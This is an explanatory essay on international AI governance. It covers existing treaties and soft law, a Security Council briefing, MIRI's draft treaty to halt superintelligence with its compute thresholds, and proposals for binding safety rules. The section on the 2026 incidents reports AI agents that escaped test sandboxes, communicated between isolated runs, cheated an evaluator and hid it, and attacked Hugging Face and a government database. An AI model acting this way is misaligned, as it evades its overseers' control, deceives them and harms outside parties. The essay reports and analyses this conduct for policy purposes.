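# International rules for advanced AI: banning malicious uses and holding developers and deployers to account

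## What is being governed, and which rules exist already

International governance of advanced AI is the effort to agree on international rules for building and using the most capable AI systems. Most of it is recent. Governments signed the first treaty on AI in September 2024, and all 193 member states of the United Nations first met to discuss the subject in July 2026. Proposals for what should come next range from a treaty that halts work on superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to separate rules in each country, with rival powers sharing little more than a crisis line.

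### Models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Because that level changes as the technology advances, a rule for frontier models needs some way to identify them. Many rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable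 as better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

The developer is the organisation that trains a model or substantially modifies it. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses it in a product, service or operation. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. The distinction matters for any rule about duties because the developer knows how the model was trained and tested, while the deployer knows who the customers are and which accounts and databases the model can reach.

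Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Under the definitions above, a user who changes the model substantially also becomes a developer, so the role extends well beyond a few large companies.

Much of the recent concern is about AI agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes these as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot responds to questions or instructions. An agent may run programs, log in to services and send messages, so its mistakes can affect things outside the conversation.

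A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, normally once they ratify it. A state ratifies a treaty by formally consenting to it, after any approval that its domestic law requires. Soft law covers declarations, standards and commitments that carry political weight but are not legally binding. Nearly all the agreements governments have reached so far on frontier AI are soft law.

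### Why one state's rules do not suffice

Very few countries can train a frontier model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures showing that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Yet more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week (UN News, 2026). Most governments are therefore responsible for citizens who depend on models that companies built under another country's law. Such a government can restrict what a company sells on its territory, and one with a large market can set conditions for entry, but it cannot inspect a training run in a foreign data centre.

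Even a developer's home country has less control over a model once it is copied. A model's weights are files, so if a developer publishes them or a thief steals them, they can run on hardware in any country, including one with no rules. A strict national law may also push some development abroad, although the cost of large data centres makes a quick move hard.

AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"). The UN General Assembly set up this body of 40 experts in 2025. A regulator who learns only of domestic incidents could miss a fault that has already appeared repeatedly abroad.

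None of this shows that every state has to join. If two countries hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest machines, an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. It would also subject other countries to terms they had no part in setting. Much of the disagreement over how many states should negotiate is about how to weigh these two effects.

### Three different dangers

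The proposals address malicious use, accidents and rivalry between states. A rule that works against one of these may do little about the others.

Malicious use means that a person or group uses a working model to cause harm. The standard example is help with a biological weapon, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends, so a model that can assist a vaccine laboratory may also assist an attacker. Because the model may be doing exactly what its user asked, remedies focus on restricting users' access, making models refuse harmful requests, and applying criminal law.

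Nobody intends the harm in an accident, so a ban on malicious use would not help. The most serious kind of accident is loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines this as the point where people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Responsibility falls first on the developer, who decides how to train the system, how to contain it during tests and when to stop.

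Rivalry can cause harm even where models work as intended and users mean well. Governments and companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to shorten their testing. A state that sees an opponent close to a decisive lead might also turn to sabotage or force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, discussed the first risk in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that companies describe themselves as locked in a race, but that the race is the product of choices and they could slow down. That may be true if they all act together, but slowing down is harder for a company acting alone, which is why proposals against rivalry usually ask for mutual restraint and some way for each side to check on the other.

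People categorize the dangers of AI differently. Bengio lists misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and says the race makes all three worse. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, worries most about "asymmetry" between those who have powerful AI and those who do not. The dangers also overlap in practice. Skill at breaking into computers is useful to a criminal, an intelligence service and an AI agent that has escaped its restrictions.

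### The instruments that already exist

UN India's *AI explained* counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, but says they are inconsistent and hardly anyone tests whether they work. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. The instruments below matter most for frontier models.

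| Instrument | Date | Members | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023; code of conduct October 2023 | The G7 countries and partner governments | Voluntary | Conduct of organisations that develop advanced AI; public reporting |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Varies by summit | Political declarations | Safety at first, later also investment, adoption and access |
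| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, four more later | Voluntary | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | States in and beyond Europe, and the EU | Treaty, binding on parties once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | None; gives evidence, not rules | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain |
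| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026, second due May 2027 | All 193 UN member states, with other groups taking part | None; a forum for discussion | Opportunities, the AI divide, safety, human rights |

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit of 2023. Under its voluntary code of conduct, organisations developing advanced AI should test for risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, protect model weights from theft and share information about incidents. A reporting framework lets companies describe publicly how they follow the code. The G7 updated that framework in May 2026, but the texts its leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues note. The process has no penalty for a company that ignores the code or reports on it vaguely.

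The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit are narrower and, on paper, tougher. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate mitigation. It also promised to assess its models against those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training, and to say what it will do as a model approaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all, which is the closest thing to a stopping rule in the table. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input where it sees fit, and no outside body can enforce the promise.

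In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes its convention as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and the EU, but not China. Parties have to assess and manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a remedy when a system violates their rights.

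The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty, but it has large gaps in its coverage of frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Parties must also address the risks from other private firms, but they may choose whether to apply the treaty's own obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

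General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created both UN bodies, and neither makes rules. The Panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs, which are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN has no power to review or approve the findings. The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Governments are meant to consider that evidence at the Global Dialogue. In written submissions before its first session in Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Panel has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

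Countries negotiate rules for military AI separately from rules for civilian AI. Hickok and colleagues list two UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI and a long-running group of government experts, who are discussing a binding instrument against autonomous weapons that break the laws of war. The same frontier model can serve both a hospital and an army, so this division reflects the history of diplomacy more than the technology.

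### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, loss of control was mostly a subject for laboratory experiments and forecasts. Then AI agents under test entered real systems belonging to other people. In the best-documented case, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, the Panel reports that between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, with no human directing the agents' individual steps throughout.

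The agents broke into Hugging Face because they had a test to pass and inferred that the answers were on its infrastructure, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the think tank IAPS. They left their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, crossed OpenAI's own network to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from about 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed and stopped them. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, several days after Hugging Face learned of the attack.

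OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in an incident database whose summaries are machine-written, also lists models from Meta and Anthropic. According to the entry, these models too escaped controlled environments, reached the internet and attacked outside platforms, and the state of Alabama opened an investigation.

The Panel's explanation of the failure, in the words of Bengio, is that three conditions for loss of control came together in a working system and not just in a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery and pushes ordinary corporate liability aside. Their objection has force,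 given how long OpenAI took to notice, but it is a little unfair to the Panel, which also called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the case. The two readings are compatible. Better containment would probably have stopped these agents, but it is unclear whether it would stop more capable ones. The Panel gives no probability for severe loss of control, and does not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

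The case occurred during testing, before any release, when binding rules are weakest. The Council of Europe convention largely excludes research on unreleased systems, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty for a similar reason. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments do cover testing, but both are voluntary.

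### Frontier AI reaches the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. France, the Council's president that month, called the meeting. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea led a further debate in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to concentrate on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

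According to the French account reported in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle* (Kilani, 2026), the agenda covered malicious use of frontier models and the possible loss of control over them. To show that this was the Council's business, France argued that AI is a question of international security because it makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters easier to obtain. France's case was helped that day when Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

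Bengio, Amodei, Delangue and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the Council. Their proposals differed considerably. Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests and ways to verify commitments. Altman asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Delangue for more openness, including wider use of open-source tools. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Delangue, whose company had been affected by one, would require developers to share the full record of what their agents did, according to Xinhua.

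The governments present disagreed more, with the United States and China taking opposite positions on global governance. France raised AI in the Council again in November, with more attention to its military uses.

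## The case for a treaty that halts development of superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal is a treaty under which states would stop work towards superintelligence until they know how to build it safely. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States and China are not worried enough to sign such a treaty, but want a text ready in case that changes.

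### Why halt, and why together

The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more until the model performs well, and even the people who run it understand little of the result. Developers therefore cannot simply give a model a goal, or look inside to see which goal it has acquired. Scher and colleagues point out that models still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and comply with prompts written to defeat their safeguards, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. They infer that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, before somebody builds a superintelligence.

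Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they might not get that chance with a misaligned superintelligence, because a system that can out-plan its makers could also stop them from switching it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The draft agreement does not depend on such certainty. It argues that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough, since regulators already demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

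Experts disagree about whether the chance is that high. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Even someone who accepts the 10 per cent needs a reason to think that a treaty would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which breaks the book's argument into separate claims, finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully that a treaty is the best remedy, or that states need it now, than that the danger is real. The draft agreement partly fills that gap.

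The case for acting together rests on how small the leads are. By one estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, that might gain a couple of years. A state that stops alone gives up its lead and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.

One reason to halt development before the danger is clearer is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Barnett (2026) gives a more practical reason in *The Closing Window*. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to police small computers as well as large data centres. The weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, so a state that deleted a dangerous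 model could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. Barnett counts as dangerous any model that could help substantially to build a dangerous successor, so states may need to stop well before superintelligence.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to assist or at least not obstruct reasonable efforts to stop others. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the draft relies on numerical limits and treats any unauthorised development beyond them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

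Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with the United States and China as members, can admit others, and acts only by consensus. The technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its head can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because no agreement would work without the United States and China, and a small council can respond faster.

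An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave every party a vote in an annual conference. It also created a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, which could order an inspection by majority vote. The newer design is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it lets each of them veto an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, both countries use their intelligence services to watch each other, and the technical body must share everything it learns with them.

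### The limits on training

Article IV turns the ban into thresholds of training compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors approve the run on site; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, except for specific exemptions |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

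The proposed agreement limits training compute as a substitute for limiting what models can do, which nobody can forecast before training. Its upper limit is slightly below the compute used to train the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned it. This limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which triggers duties rather than a ban. The limit is low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because later models will be able to do more with the same compute.

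The lower limit is meant to spare hobbyists and small laboratories. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, and models trained with that much computation have so far appeared harmless. The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. States cannot recall the open-weight models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them on a large scale.

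All these numbers are guesses, as the authors say. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test newly trained models and use the results to revise the thresholds.

### Chips and research

Limits on training are hard to enforce if states do not know where the chips are. Article V gives each party 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The cut-off fits the training limits because sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

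Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories and lets the Council cap annual production, so that no party can build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty. Under Article VII, inspectors check that chips run existing models and do not train new ones. If they cannot tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is probably the most unusual part of the draft. Without these restrictions, a cap on compute would lose its effect, perhaps quickly, because research reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about four years a developer could reproduce a 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the wait to a little over one year.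 Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

The treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must prohibit. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need a national agency with power to punish violations. The proposal cites as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A less strict precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed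 to refrain from certain genetic experiments.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep these narrow. They would ban a better general training method, for example, but not a better cancer detector. The line probably won't stay that clear, since a technique invented for one model often works in others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research states should ban, the question scientists would most want answered. The authors take comfort that the top companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But as Barnett notes, rules aimed at human researchers would do much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

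Much would remain legal. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. Small training runs would need no permission, and the draft encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also exempt larger runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety tests.

The agreement would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models were judged unable to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If newer models can do more, the agreement is too weak by the proposal's own reasoning. States would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them, which the proposal describes as much harder and perhaps impossible.

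### Violators and outsiders

Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and allows up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in any one country. If one party suspects another of breaking the treaty, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can respond to a violation by imposing more monitoring, demanding that the state give up hardware, or calling for sanctions.

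Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It has to limit its action to stopping the project, say publicly what would end the action, and seek no territory or change of government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, so a party does not need permission to act.

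States that stay outside would face the same threat of force. They would also lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and members could stop them from renting chips over the internet. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. That is plausible for now, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan's status is awkward for a treaty that China co-leads, so the proposal is for Taiwan to accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

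Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes starting with the middle powers, which would adopt the verification rules and then restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with everyone outside the group, including superpowers.

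Article XV allows a country to withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The country would therefore leave without a frontier AI industry, and it would remain subject to Article XII after withdrawing.

### A staged route

The proposal includes an illustrative route by which states would adopt all this in stages. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also start to track chips at home and research ways to check each other. The second stage adds secure lines between officials, confidential annual disclosures about the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, states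 would negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are to solve the problems that made the halt necessary, and then to build superintelligence with safeguards.

The early stages would be useful even to governments that never reach the fourth stage. But they take time, which puts the proposal in some tension with itself. The annotations to the earlier draft say the situation is already out of hand, and therefore advise against smaller steps that merely keep the option of a halt open. Barnett, also at MIRI, now recommends steps of roughly that kind because they cost little and governments might accept them.

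### The 2023 compute cap

The idea of a treaty based on training compute is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the MIRI draft, and regulating those from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. States would review the limits at least once a year and expect to lower them as methods improved. The treaty would take effect sixty days after any two states had ratified it.

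Miotti would have states report large concentrations of hardware, but the draft does not define "large", does not require anyone to move chips, and leaves the international agency to later negotiations. It also does not restrict research. It handles better algorithms only by lowering the compute cap, which would eventually cover ordinary computers. The draft is stricter on existing models than its successor, by Scher and colleagues. It bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, which by 2023 would already have covered GPT-4, trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep existing models and focus on stopping future ones, which is much easier to ask of a public that uses these models every day.

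### How a halt would end

Most advocates of a halt want it to end eventually, but it is harder to say how. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt the popular shortcut of having AI systems do the alignment research, because people would first need AI that is capable enough to help and trustworthy enough to rely on.

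Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies what would show that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set rules for early withdrawal, often letting a state leave if it cites "extraordinary events" and gives some months' notice. Such clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many states still do not accept that North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

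Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. The most important test was accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real level of risk even when companies try to game it. The less important tests were how much freedom the condition leaves to states, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether it has a precedent. The grades on the first three tests were as follows.

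| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | State freedom | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
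| Criteria to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

Progress in preparedness scores best on the most important points, but nobody can yet say how much progress is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the exit criteria. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states committed to research before they agreed on cuts. But because AI moves faster, the restrictions would start at once, before the exit criteria are settled.

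The parties would still have to approve the criteria, since some will worry more than others and none would want to hand the decision over entirely. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the limit by two more years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The right to withdraw is a safeguard in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would drop it if no such country existed.

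My main doubt about this design (to put it in the third person, the main doubt a negotiator might have) concerns the default.

The limit lapses if the parties agree on nothing, so a state that wants to end it can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto any loosening, even after the danger had passed.

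A long halt may also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the stock of computing power keeps growing. A country that cheats can then reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rivals less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism matters for a halt that might last decades. It makes the cap on chip production in Article VI seem essential, but the draft leaves that cap to the Council's discretion.

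### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak commercial or military secrets, and that some of the new powers could serve an authoritarian government. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

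The largest certain drawback of a halt is probably the loss of benefits from more advanced AI. Supporters reply that narrow medical and scientific AI could continue, and that the halt only postpones the other benefits. This partly answers the objection, but a general-purpose model may help with problems for which nobody would build a specialized one, and people who die of a disease during the halt do not get the delayed cure. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe, and someone who puts it at one in a thousand will reasonably answer differently from someone who puts it at one in ten.

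A second worry is that the treaty could entrench power. Governments would track researchers and oversee every large cluster of AI chips. Two countries could amend the agreement for everyone, while the other parties could only make recommendations. A French laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for a training run that takes sixteen chips little more than a week. Proponents answer that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also argue that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. The comparison with the present course is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less useful for judging milder regulation, which would carry less of both risks.

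Enforcing the treaty by force would also be dangerous. The paper replies that states already act against threats of this size, with or without a treaty, and that written conditions for using force make misuse less likely. Its examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of those targets had nuclear weapons, but the countries most able to build superintelligence do, and a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. The legal basis is also weak. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Members also cannot sign away the rights of a country that never joined.

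Other researchers who take superintelligence seriously doubt that restriction is the right aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, and that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, nobody could yet write reliable requirements for building one safely.

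## The case for binding safety rules under an international body

Supporters of binding safety rules share many of the worries behind calls for a halt, but they would let a developer continue, though only as long as it can show outsiders that the risk is acceptable. The rules would be compulsory and the same in all countries, and an international institution would oversee them.

The case for binding rules rests on competition, since a company that spends months on safety tests falls behind unless its rivals have to run the same tests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This request stops short of binding rules, but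 such rules would need those tools.

Voluntary rules also tend to lack an outside inspector. On 29 September 2026, American AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

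A national regulator could fill that gap for models trained at home, but not for those trained abroad. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, gives this limit as the main reason for countries to cooperate on safety.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms makers, arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He then recruited other leaders, partly by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026).

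Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

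The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the Call as seeking binding safety measures, which is only partly right. The Call is not legally binding. It uses the word "mandatory" only for the tests it requests from companies, and making those tests mandatory would require a law. The institution could bring states together, but the text does not mention any power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run. Governments that wanted anything from a small secretariat to a full inspectorate could sign, which probably made signatures easier to collect.

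The official launch list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and represents 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Call was open to further signatures, so another state may have joined overnight.

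The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea to that list, and warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. That caution seems right for France, which convened the Security Council on frontier AI two days after the launch and in November issued its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It also seems right for Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during its coming G20 presidency. In November, Britain agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work with Norway on subjects including international AI governance.

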